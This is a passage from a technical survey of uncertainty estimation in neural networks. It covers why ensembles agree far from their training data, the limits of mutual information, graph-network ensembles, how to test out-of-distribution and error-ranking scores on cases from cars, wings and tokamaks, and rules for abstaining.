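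Weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, would also destroy the ranking. In the two-feature example, it shrinks every member's second weight to zero, so they all predict 0 at $(0,3)$ and the spread disappears.

### A ceiling on disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, is at most $\ln M$ for $M$ members, even when they contradict each other completely. The average prediction gives every class at least $1/M$ of the probability that any one member gives it, so a member's log probability can exceed the average's by at most $\ln M$. Mutual information is the mean of this excess, so it has the same limit. It reaches the limit only if no two members give probability to the same class.

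Aldomà and colleagues argue that different degrees of shift can get similar scores. When five members each predict a different class with certainty, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.61 nats, and an input further from the training data can't raise it. Adding members would raise that maximum but would not make their predictions differ.

The ceiling doesn't explain why mutual information failed to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs in the experiment. If it did, the house numbers would have scored just below the ceiling, higher than most of the photographs. The house numbers did tend to have high total entropy, but so did many difficult photographs, so rejecting high-entropy images would also reject many valid ones.

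Mutual information also rose roughly as the logarithm of the aleatoric uncertainty. When Aldomà and colleagues increased the proportion of house numbers in the test set, the average mutual information at a given aleatoric level fell. The networks' outputs therefore disagreed less on house numbers than on photographs with the same aleatoric uncertainty.

This doesn't happen with every ensemble. Mutual information separated the same two datasets well in tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, whose networks were far more accurate. Poorly trained networks give uncertain predictions on many familiar photographs, so unfamiliar images stand out less.

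### Disagreement that averages out in large models

Large models have another reason to agree. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch describes what happens when each member of an ensemble is itself the average of several networks. If the networks are independent, the average of 12 varies only a twelfth as much as a single one, measured by variance. The total disagreement between the networks splits exactly into two parts:

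$$\text{total}=\text{disagreement between groups}+\text{disagreement within groups}.$$

As the groups grow, the first part goes to zero. The networks still disagree, but an observer who sees only the group averages can't detect it.

Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups in several ways, from 24 groups of one network each to two groups of 12. With larger groups, the mutual information for images of house numbers shrank towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. Part of that fall may come from having fewer groups to compare, since the number of networks was fixed.

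Kirsch suspects that a wide network works like such a group, because its later layers average over many units. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks of various widths on handwritten digits. As the width increased, mutual information fell on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the AUROC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly, because mutual information fell even more for the familiar digits. Other researchers, whom Kirsch cites, found that the same kind of network did get much worse at OOD detection when trained on CIFAR-10.

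The explanation remains a hypothesis. Kirsch connects it to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, but calls the connection speculative. The explanation also fits poorly with Young's linear result, where the random starting weights permanently affect predictions away from the data.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network makes predictions for the nodes of a network, such as sensors along a road system, by repeatedly mixing each node's information with that of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight datasets. One task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network. Lower values are better in both columns.

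| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve for every node | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant bell curve but had a far worse likelihood, because its predicted variances were much too small. A single network had the same problem, and averaging five barely reduced it. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at nodes where the speed was known.

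On the other datasets, ensembles did better than the constant prediction but only slightly better than a single network. In the studies of image models that Vieira and colleagues use for comparison, an ensemble typically gives the correct outputs about 20% more likelihood than one network does. For graphs, the gain was below 1% in classification and usually about 5% in regression, with a maximum of roughly 14%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. On data with covariate shift, where disagreement should be most useful, the gain was below 3%.

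Even these gains came mostly from better predictions. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its total variance with the aleatoric part alone. On two of the three regression datasets, the likelihood hardly changed, so disagreement between members had contributed almost nothing to it. Averaging the members' weights generally produced a network that did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members computed nearly the same function with different weights.

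Mixing between neighbours may explain this agreement. Suppose an unlabelled node has two neighbours, both labelled 0, and every member reproduces those labels exactly. If a member predicts $v$ for the unlabelled node, the squared differences along the two edges add up to $2v^2$. Mixing keeps these differences small. If $2v^2$ averages at most 0.02 across members, the variance of $v$ can't exceed 0.01.

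For a whole graph whose members fit all the labels exactly, Vieira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{total variance between members}\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' average sum of squared differences along edges, and $E_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum among all fits to the labels. The number $\lambda$ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones, so the bound allows more disagreement far from the data but doesn't guarantee any. It also doesn't show whether the value the members agree on is correct, because the true value at the middle node could be anything.

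### When agreement is correct

Some agreement far from the data is justified. If every bean above 9 g is a B, the versions of the sorter should agree about a 12 g bean, and a score that flags it raises a false alarm. Disagreement can also be spurious. In Young's linear model, someone who knows the true weights has no epistemic uncertainty, yet the ensemble's variance is still $\alpha^2\|Px\|^2$.

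The traffic data show that low epistemic uncertainty can't always explain the members' agreement. There, the Gaussian process had larger uncertainties away from the labelled nodes and a much better likelihood. The other graph datasets have no such comparison, so low disagreement on them may partly mean that there was little epistemic uncertainty to find.

### More diverse members

When training causes members to agree, changing the penalty can keep them apart. An anchored ensemble gives each member its own random starting weights and penalises movement away from them. In the two-feature example, this preserves the variation in the second weight that ordinary weight decay would remove. If the starting weights also come from the right prior, with $\alpha=\tau$, the spread equals the correct variance. But a training input of $(1,0)$ contains no information about $\tau$, so the user has to supply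 it.

Ulmer and Cinà found that an anchored ensemble had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty on the half-moons data than an ordinary ensemble, though the evidence is a set of plots for one toy problem. Their theorem still applies wherever its assumption holds. Far from the data, the predictions of an anchored ensemble of ReLU classifiers become fixed, as in any other ReLU ensemble, but its members are more likely to disagree.

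Diversity among ensemble members doesn't help if they all ignore the evidence that something has changed. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict what a simulated robot will see next as it pushes a block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while the disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised the disagreement by 13%.

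To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed the block's motion from the earlier frames that the networks receive. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, so the networks were hardly using that motion, although it is where a slippery floor would show. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix the problem. But they didn't train one, and their three networks had only about 5% of the original model's training steps. Networks with different image encoders might also use different evidence, and Khan and Šiljak list testing this as future work.

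*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related limit in an ensemble of five. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in predicted features was 0.678 when the actions resembled those in the training data. With random actions it was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero.

### Recovering hidden sub-ensembles

If a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, one could try to extract its members. Kirsch took a single wide network trained on handwritten digits and learned ten masks, each of which keeps some of the weights and drops the rest. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from each other and still classified the digits correctly. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information, a measure of their disagreement, as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Although the masks restored almost all of the disagreement, the entropy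 of the original network still detected pictures of clothing better than the entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction.

For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a shortcut that needs no training. These models usually average their features over all parts of the image before classifying it. Skipping that step gives a separate prediction for each part, up to 49 per image for the residual networks. On new photographs of familiar ImageNet classes, rejecting predictions by how much the parts disagreed gave better accuracy and likelihood overall than rejecting them by the original model's entropy, but calibration error was worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain images.

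Kirsch calls these results "mixed but promising". They provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the photographs came from familiar classes. Disagreement between parts of an image may also arise simply because one part shows a dog and another only grass.

### Training on invented inputs

The most direct remedy is to train the predictor to have a specified level of uncertainty where there are no data. Hein and colleagues did this for image classifiers by filling half of each training batch with noise images and training the networks to assign all classes equal probability on them. The networks learned this for the noise images but remained overconfident on slightly altered ones. Hein and colleagues therefore searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on images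 from unrelated datasets, while test error on the original task stayed about the same.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, for a ReLU network, this class eventually outweighs all the original ones as the input moves away from the data. That rules out arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong class in the limit, but the proof doesn't show how far the input must move before the extra class outweighs the others.

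Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, applied the idea to regression. Their model has separate networks for the mean and the variance, and without extra training the variance is arbitrary far from the data. They first train the mean network. Then they copy some training inputs, move the copies step by step towards lower estimated density, and train the variance network to output a chosen prior variance there. Because the mean is already fixed, training on the moved copies can't make the predicted means worse. In a toy problem, copies just outside the data were enough to correct the variance further away.

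Segonne and colleagues compared nine methods on 24 regression datasets, half of which had a gap cut into the training data. Their method had the best average on 21 datasets when scored on a training objective that only two or three of the methods share. That result is less impressive because the objective rewards staying close to the prior. On the likelihood of the test data, their method was best on only 2 datasets, against 5 for the same model without invented inputs and 11 for a Bayesian neural network. They accept the lower likelihood in exchange for safer uncertainty estimates.

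The gaps were also in the middle of the data, so the benchmark tested interpolation more than distant inputs. Far from the data, the method returns the level of uncertainty its user chose, which reduces overconfidence but does not estimate the actual error. The method also needs an estimate of the input density to decide where to place the invented inputs. Segonne and colleagues found that a rough estimate was enough in their experiments, but they call this dependence the method's main limitation.

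## Testing whether a score can be trusted

Candidate outputs agree far from the data in some networks and not in others, and a density score that detects one shift can miss the next. The formula of a score therefore can't settle whether to trust it. Someone has to test it on the predictor that will use it, in five steps:

1. State what the score is supposed to do.
2. Choose several shifts, from mild to severe.
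3. Hold out whole regions or groups of data instead of random rows.
4. Compare the score with plain baselines.
5. Report the results for each shift separately.

### Three different claims

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The score flags unfamiliar inputs | AUROC with OOD inputs as the positive cases |
| The score ranks errors | AUROC with wrong predictions as the positive cases, or the rank correlation between score and error |
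| The score gives the size of the error | How often the true value falls inside the stated interval, and the ratio of actual to predicted error |

For the last claim, suppose a model predicts a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for input $i$ and makes an error $e_i$. The root mean square of $e_i/\sigma_i$, called z-RMS, should be close to 1. A z-RMS of 3 means the errors are typically three times as large as the model predicted.

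Most published evidence concerns the first claim. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests OOD detection as a stand-in test for epistemic uncertainty, and *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found no earlier work specifically on whether epistemic scores are calibrated. But a score can pass the first test perfectly and fail the second. Suppose a model reads four scans from the hospital that supplied its training data and four from a new hospital.

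| Uncertainty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | old | old | old | old | new | new | new | new |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every scan from the new hospital scores higher than every scan from the old one, so the AUROC for OOD detection is 1. But the wrong answer has the higher score in only 8 of the 16 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, no better than guessing.

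Pooling the data can hide this failure. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of scans from the old hospital and 50% from the new one, with equally many scans from each. A score that rates every scan from the new hospital as more uncertain than every scan from the old one, but ranks scans at random within each hospital, gets a pooled AUROC of 0.74 for detecting errors. Within either hospital it does no better than chance, so results need to be reported separately for each shift.

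### Shifts, held-out groups and baselines

A near shift might be scans from a different machine, and a far shift scans of a different organ. It helps to measure how much the predictor's error rises at each level, because missing a shift that barely raises the error costs little. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares the two increases in a growth ratio:

$$\text{growth ratio}=\frac{\text{mean predicted }\sigma\text{ under shift}\,/\,\text{mean predicted }\sigma\text{ on familiar inputs}}{\text{error under shift}\,/\,\text{error on familiar inputs}}.$$

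When the ratio is below 1, the score grows more slowly than the error. Multiplying every $\sigma$ by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so calibration on familiar data can't correct a low ratio.

Random splits make these tests too easy. If one frame of a video is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test frame is hardly new. Whole hospitals, machines or months should be held out for testing. For numeric inputs, holding out everything past a cut-off, such as all beans above 7 g, tests extrapolation. Holding out a middle range tests interpolation, which is usually easier. The number of held-out groups also limits how precise the result can be, because a thousand scans from two new hospitals are still a sample of only two hospitals.

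The baselines should include the network's highest class probability (its softmax confidence), nearest-neighbour distance, a KDE alone and spread alone. Without the last two, nobody can tell whether combining density and spread helped. The ImageNet results for NUQ left this question open. A trivial baseline is also worth trying. In the mass-spectra study, the length of the candidate list beat every distance to the training data, and in the graph-network study, a constant bell curve had a better likelihood than an ensemble on the traffic data.

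### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, so no choice of test will fix them. A detector built on a classifier's features checks whether those features are far from the training features, while one built on its class probabilities checks whether the classifier is unsure which familiar class to choose. Neither checks whether the input came from a different distribution, and training only on familiar classes doesn't push a classifier to learn what would be needed to tell.

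The study of overlapping cat and dog features also looked at familiar images for which high uncertainty is reasonable. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Uncertainty was much higher on these than on other familiar images, and scores based on class probabilities separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

OOD inputs were also often accepted as familiar. Across 14 image models, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, over 60% of OOD images also passed on average. Pictures of striped textures were nearly impossible to distinguish from familiar images by score. A text experiment used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, passed, which is no better than a random score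 would do.

Popular remedies helped only in places:

- **Adding the two kinds of score.** The sum of a normalised Mahalanobis distance and a normalised confidence score beat both parts for some models on textures, but had no clear advantage on two other OOD sets.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
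- **Epistemic uncertainty.** They put a Bayesian last layer on fixed features. As the familiar training data grew, the layer's weights became nearly certain and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single network.

Accepting an out-of-distribution input can be defended if the model answers it correctly, since the purpose of these scores is often to catch bad predictions, whatever distribution the input came from. For example, SNLI has the same task as Multi-NLI but different sentences, so it is right to accept those that BART answers correctly. This defense doesn't apply to inputs from new classes, because every available answer is wrong.

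Using low density as a sign that an input is OOD can be justified under one assumption. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD rises with $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over some bounded range, the numerator is constant there, and ranking inputs by low density is the best ranking possible. This assumption is open to dispute, and what counts as "evenly" depends on how the input is recorded and, in a network, on the features.

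The argument about epistemic uncertainty applies only to models whose parameters the familiar data can determine, such as a linear layer on fixed features. By contrast, a Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$ keeps at least 86% of its prior variance one length scale beyond the last training point, no matter how many training points there are.

No remedy helps when the features have collapsed, and only a test on the relevant kind of input will reveal the problem. A good AUROC on one OOD set is therefore weak evidence that the score will work on another.

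### How well density ranks errors under shift

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested the second claim for scores that need only one network. They call the property calibration, but they measured ranking, using the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions. They corrupted CIFAR images in 15 ways, such as noise and motion blur, at five severity levels. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from Cityscapes and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in which the sun gradually sank or the rain grew heavier.

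| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (density) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Density was the worst of the five scores everywhere. In CARLA it did worse than guessing, so wrongly labelled pixels tended to have slightly higher density than correctly labelled ones. The figures pool clean and shifted images, which should have favoured any score that merely detects the shift, as in the hospital example. Postels and colleagues suggest that features carry a lot of information unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

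They conclude that SNGP is the only single-network method that consistently beats plain entropy, but their table shows it doing slightly worse than entropy in CARLA. SNGP does, however, derive its uncertainty from its predictions, whereas the density ignores them.

The result is strong evidence against ranking errors by density alone. It is weaker evidence against Deep Deterministic Uncertainty as originally proposed, because that method's two-step rule, which filters inputs by density and then uses entropy for those that pass, wasn't tested here.

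### Are the two scores really different?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether the usual formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty produce two distinct scores. Of the 19 methods reimplemented, 12 give a distribution over class probabilities, which allows entropy to be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10.

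Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much is unavoidable by correlating the models' epistemic scores with the disagreement between human annotators, and got at most 0.45. I would not rely on that number, because even the scores meant to capture ambiguity mostly had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 with the same human data.

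 The annotations are coarse and full of ties, which lowers every correlation with them, so the unavoidable share could be well above 0.45.

The better evidence is the low rank correlation, 0.15, between a Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted images and had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement. Low correlation is not enough by itself, since a random number is uncorrelated with everything. Each score also has to do well on its own task, but this Mahalanobis score had been trained on the kind of corruption used in the test.

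Later work hasn't settled the matter. In 2025, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues got a low correlation on street videos, partly because the weights were chosen to lower it. In 2026, Wizgall and colleagues proposed a framework with known ground truth, which such comparisons have mostly lacked. For now, a team that publishes two scores should report their rank correlation and test each score on both tasks. If the epistemic score predicts annotator disagreement as well as the aleatoric score does, the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" mean little.

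### Cars, wings and crashes

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tests all three claims on networks that replace slow engineering simulations. In the car test, the networks learned to predict air pressure and friction on Fastback cars, which have a sloping rear. The test set had 100 new Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks, which have a fairly similar shape, and 100 Estatebacks, which have a much blunter rear. The epistemic score was the variance of a Gaussian process on the network's features, the spread of 20 dropout passes, or the spread of a five-member ensemble.

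| Epistemic score | Body style | Growth of the score | Growth of the error | AUROC against Fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Notchback | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian process | Estateback | 1.04 | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| Dropout | Notchback | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | Estateback | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | Notchback | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | Estateback | 1.11 | 1.35 | 0.88 |

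The growth columns are for pressure. No score reliably distinguished Notchbacks from Fastbacks, but the error on Notchbacks rose by only about 5%, so this failure mattered little. The ensemble detected the shift to Estatebacks well but understated the increase in error, since its spread rose by 11% while its error rose by 35%.

Within a single car, all three scores helped locate errors. The rank correlation between score and error across the surface was about 0.55 for dropout and the ensemble and 0.61 for the Gaussian process. Including a learned estimate of the remaining error raised the Gaussian process's correlation to between 0.71 and 0.73. The ensemble was the best at detecting Estatebacks, but it was no better than the others at finding where a prediction was wrong.

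Before rescaling, the intervals were too narrow. Those meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 51% with dropout and 68% with the ensemble. The Gaussian process reached 90%, but mostly because of the learned error term, since its epistemic standard deviation was under a tenth of the total. Rescaling on 100 separate Fastbacks brought all three methods to about 95% on new Fastbacks, and coverage on Estatebacks stayed between 91% and 95%.

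The same repair failed on aircraft wings, where the test cases had angles of attack up to about 2.5 degrees outside the training range. After rescaling on familiar cases, the z-RMS under this shift was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout looks better partly because its predictions were already much less accurate on familiar wings. The Gaussian process's epistemic score detected the shifted cases with an AUROC of 0.91, but badly underestimated the effect of the shift.

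In a third test, networks predicted how a car's structure deforms in a crash. Two of the seven held-out runs were much harder than the rest because the structure rebounded. The Gaussian process's error on those two was 3.5 times its error on the other five, but its predicted uncertainty was the same. With dropout, the error on the two harder runs was 1.8 times the error on the others, and the spread was slightly smaller. These designs lay inside the range of the training data, so a distance score would not be expected to flag them either. Seven runs is a small sample, but averaging over all runs hides this kind of failure.

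Engineers usually care about a derived number such as drag, and its uncertainty score needs a separate test. Adding up the ensemble's pointwise variances as if they were independent gave a standard deviation for drag 15 to 22 times smaller than the one found by computing drag separately from each member. Neither estimate tracked the actual drag error consistently enough to rank the methods.

### Fusion plasma and a spacecraft gyroscope

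Spread did better in a fusion problem. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and a controller needs to know how fast a vertical drift of the plasma would grow. An accurate solver takes about three minutes per case. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate the solver's output in milliseconds, using measured states of the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and simulated states of a newer machine, SPARC. When they split the data for training and testing, they kept all states from each plasma discharge together.

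They sorted the test cases by the spread of a five-member ensemble. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter with the least spread and 18.3 in the quarter with the most. This ranking is useful, but they did not compare it with the obvious baseline of sorting by predicted growth rate alone, which might have worked nearly as well. The growth rates run from 5 to 1,200 per second, and large values tend to come with large errors and large spreads.

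The intervals became less reliable farther from the training data. Those meant to contain 90% of the solver's values contained 89% on C-Mod, 87% on SPARC and 81% on SPARC states with extreme shapes or pressures.

In a harder test, Kumar and colleagues trained the ensemble on C-Mod alone and applied it to SPARC states whose basic parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. The error was 2.3 times as large as that of an ensemble trained on both machines, and the spread was 3.2 times as large. Unlike in the engineering tests, the spread grew by a larger factor than the error. An alarm set at twice the average spread on validation data flagged 67% of the SPARC states, compared with 12% after joint training. With C-Mod training alone, a third of the states still raised no alarm. It matters most whether the predictions for those states were accurate, which the flag rate doesn't show.

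De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues tested only the first claim in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026). Their network corrects the slow drift of a spacecraft's gyroscope. They disturbed simulated sensor readings with correlated noise, vibration, extra drift and frozen star-tracker signals, at three levels of severity. The spread of five networks' outputs rose at each level, with little overlap between levels. The predicted noise variance also rose, but with much more overlap.

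The experiment did not compare the spread with the correction error, so it doesn't show that more disagreement means a worse correction. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the predicted-noise score rose faster than the error as the disturbances got stronger. The paper also contradicts itself about the training data. It describes the disturbances as absent from training, but later says that the ensembles were retrained with them. If the retraining did include them, the disturbed readings were not OOD for those networks. A simple measure of how much the sensor signal fluctuates would have been a good baseline, because it might separate the three disturbance levels without any network.

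### Two traps

Judging an epistemic score by its correlation with a kernel density estimate can be misleading. Klein (2025) describes one such metric, EUC, in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. The idea behind it is common. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), for example, treats epistemic uncertainty as roughly inversely proportional to density. The variance formula behind NUQ gives exactly that relation for a local average with the same noise everywhere.

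In general, though, this check assumes that density predicts error, which is what a test should establish. The KDE itself would rank first, with a perfect correlation, even on a task where density is unrelated to error. The check would also penalize a model that extrapolates correctly and is rightly confident. The result also depends on the bandwidth. With the five beans, changing it from 0.2 to 1 reversed which of two new beans was more familiar, and it would reverse which of two epistemic scores looked better. Correlation with a KDE can describe what a score responds to, but testing whether the score works requires comparing it with the model's errors.

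The other mistake is tuning a score on the same OOD set used to report its results. The Mahalanobis score in the 2024 benchmark was trained to detect ImageNet corruptions of severity two and tested on corruptions of the same severity. It ranked first in that test but had no advantage at severity three.

Choosing among many settings, such as bandwidths, layers and thresholds, has the same effect without any training. Suppose someone tries 20 worthless scores on 50 familiar and 50 OOD inputs. Each has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so if they are independent, the best of the 20 will reach about 0.61 by luck. A threshold can usually be set using familiar data alone. If a setting needs OOD examples, they should come from different shifts than the ones in the report.

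### Sorting flagged inputs by cause

Once a score has flagged some inputs, it helps to know why. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, use kernel densities to sort them. They divide a labelled validation set by true class $c$ and predicted class $c'$, and write $V_{c\to c'}$ for each group. The confusion density matrix for an input $x$ has the entries

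$$P_{c,c'}(x)=\frac{1}{|V_{c\to c'}|}\sum_{x_j\in V_{c\to c'}}K\big(g(x),g(x_j)\big),$$

where $g$ extracts the network's features. Each entry measures how close $x$ is to validation examples that met a particular fate. If the network predicts class $\hat c$ for $x$, three scores follow:

- **Out of distribution:** $1/\hat p(x)$, where $\hat p$ is the kernel density of the training data.
- **Boundary:** $\sum_{c\ne\hat c}P_{c,c}(x)$, the closeness to correctly labelled examples of other classes.
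- **Past mistakes:** $\sum_{c\ne\hat c}P_{c,\hat c}(x)$, the closeness to examples that the network wrongly labelled $\hat c$.

Suppose the bean sorter has a validation set of five beans. It correctly labelled two A beans, of 3.5 and 4.5 g, and two B beans, of 5.5 and 6.5 g. It mislabelled a 5.8 g A bean as B. With an unscaled Gaussian kernel and $h=0.5$ g, four new inputs get these scores.

| Input | Prediction | Boundary | Past mistakes | Cause, with both cut-offs at 0.2 |
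|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 g | A | 0.25 | 0 | Boundary |
| 5.1 g | B | 0.25 | 0.38 | Both |
| 5.9 g | B | 0.01 | 0.98 | Past mistakes |
| 15 g | B | 0 | 0 | Out of distribution, because the training density is practically zero |

Flagged inputs that exceed no cut-off go into a remainder group. Counting the inputs in each group shows what kind of input an uncertainty score mostly flags, and Sun and colleagues propose comparing scores this way.

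Each entry is an average over its own group, so the single mislabelled bean was enough to give the 5.9 g bean a score of 0.98. More correctly labelled B beans nearby would not have lowered it. When mistakes are rare, one should check how many examples each entry averages.

The cut-off for out-of-distribution inputs is the lowest density at any training point. Each training point's density includes the kernel centred on that point, which a new input lacks. With a narrow bandwidth in a large feature space, practically every new input would therefore fall below the cut-off, even familiar ones. Setting the cut-off at a low percentile of the densities of held-out familiar inputs avoids this.

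The sorting also relies on the same features as the density scores that raise many of the flags. If the network maps a mouse onto the features of a typical cat, the matrix will place the mouse close to correctly labelled cats and won't mark it as suspicious. The matrix can therefore explain the flags that a score raises, but not find the inputs that the score missed.

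## Using the scores to abstain, gather data or restrain an optimiser

To decide when a predictor should abstain, we need to know how likely its answer is to be wrong. To decide which inputs to label, we need to know where a label would improve the predictor. To search for outputs that the predictor rates highly, we need a score that stays reliable at the points the search picks out, which is harder to get. A score can work well for one of these uses and badly for the others.

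### When to abstain

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of $\lambda$. If we knew the lowest achievable error at an input, we would minimise expected loss by answering when that error is at most $\lambda$ and abstaining otherwise.

We only have an estimate of it, so Kotelevskii and colleagues turn the decision into a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the error exceeds $\lambda$, and the predictor answers only if the data contradict this. With NUQ's local average $\hat\eta$ and its standard deviation $\hat\tau$, the rule is to answer if

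$$\min(\hat\eta,1-\hat\eta)+z_{1-\beta}\,\hat\tau\le\lambda.$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted chance of answering when the true error is too high, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is the $1-\beta$ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for $\beta=0.05$.

If $\lambda=0.1$ and 95% of the labels near an input are B, the estimated error is 0.05, below the penalty for abstaining. With the equivalent of 20 labels nearby, $\hat\tau$ is 0.049 and the left side is 0.13, so the predictor abstains. With 400 labels the left side is 0.07, so the predictor answers. It starts answering at about 52 labels. The rule gets stricter with more classes because it divides $\beta$ by the number of classes. For 100 classes, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.29.

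Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that the expected cost of this rule at an input approaches the lowest possible cost as the training set grows. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The density of the training distribution at the input is above zero.
- The bandwidth shrinks, but slowly enough that the number of training points within reach keeps growing.
- $\beta$ is below ½, so that the margin counts against answering.
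- The density and the class probabilities change smoothly.

Under these conditions both the bias of the local average and its random error vanish, and the margin vanishes with them.

The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how much data is enough. In the finite-sample bound behind it, the bias and the random error both have the density in the denominator. Where the density is a hundredth as high, getting the same random error at the same bandwidth takes a hundred times as many training points. Where the density is zero, as it is for the 15 g object in the bean sorter, more data from the same source never adds a nearby training point, and the theorem doesn't apply.

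The rule's check for zero density rarely catches such inputs when the kernel is Gaussian, so the check needs a cut-off above zero, chosen using held-out familiar inputs.

### Why errors call for total uncertainty

A wrong answer costs the same whether it comes from noise or from ignorance. For rejecting errors, the right score is therefore total uncertainty.

Suppose a predictor must abstain on half of 200 inputs. On 100 ambiguous inputs, its error rate is 40%, with no excess risk. On the other 100, which are less familiar, its error rate is 15%, of which 10 points are excess risk. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty rejects the less familiar inputs and leaves an error rate of 40%, whereas ranking by total uncertainty rejects the ambiguous ones and leaves 15%. In the mass-spectra study, total entropy also did better than mutual information at every cut-off.

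A simple measure of total uncertainty can be enough for deciding when to abstain. When Kotelevskii and colleagues tested abstention on paraphrase recognition, the network's highest class probability did about as well as NUQ, SNGP or dropout.

If abstaining means handing the input to another predictor, the choice depends on which of the two has the lower error. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, tried this for forecasting where cars will drive. Their neural network was more accurate on familiar roads, while a planner that assumes drivers make progress and avoid collisions was steadier on unfamiliar ones. They trained both on cars leaving a roundabout by one exit and tested them on all exits. The table gives the average error in metres.

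| Forecast from | Familiar exit | All exits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.53 | 2.96 |
| Planner only | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Switching when five networks disagree | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Switching when the input looks unlike the training data | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Switching when a classifier predicts a large error | 0.54 | 0.68 |

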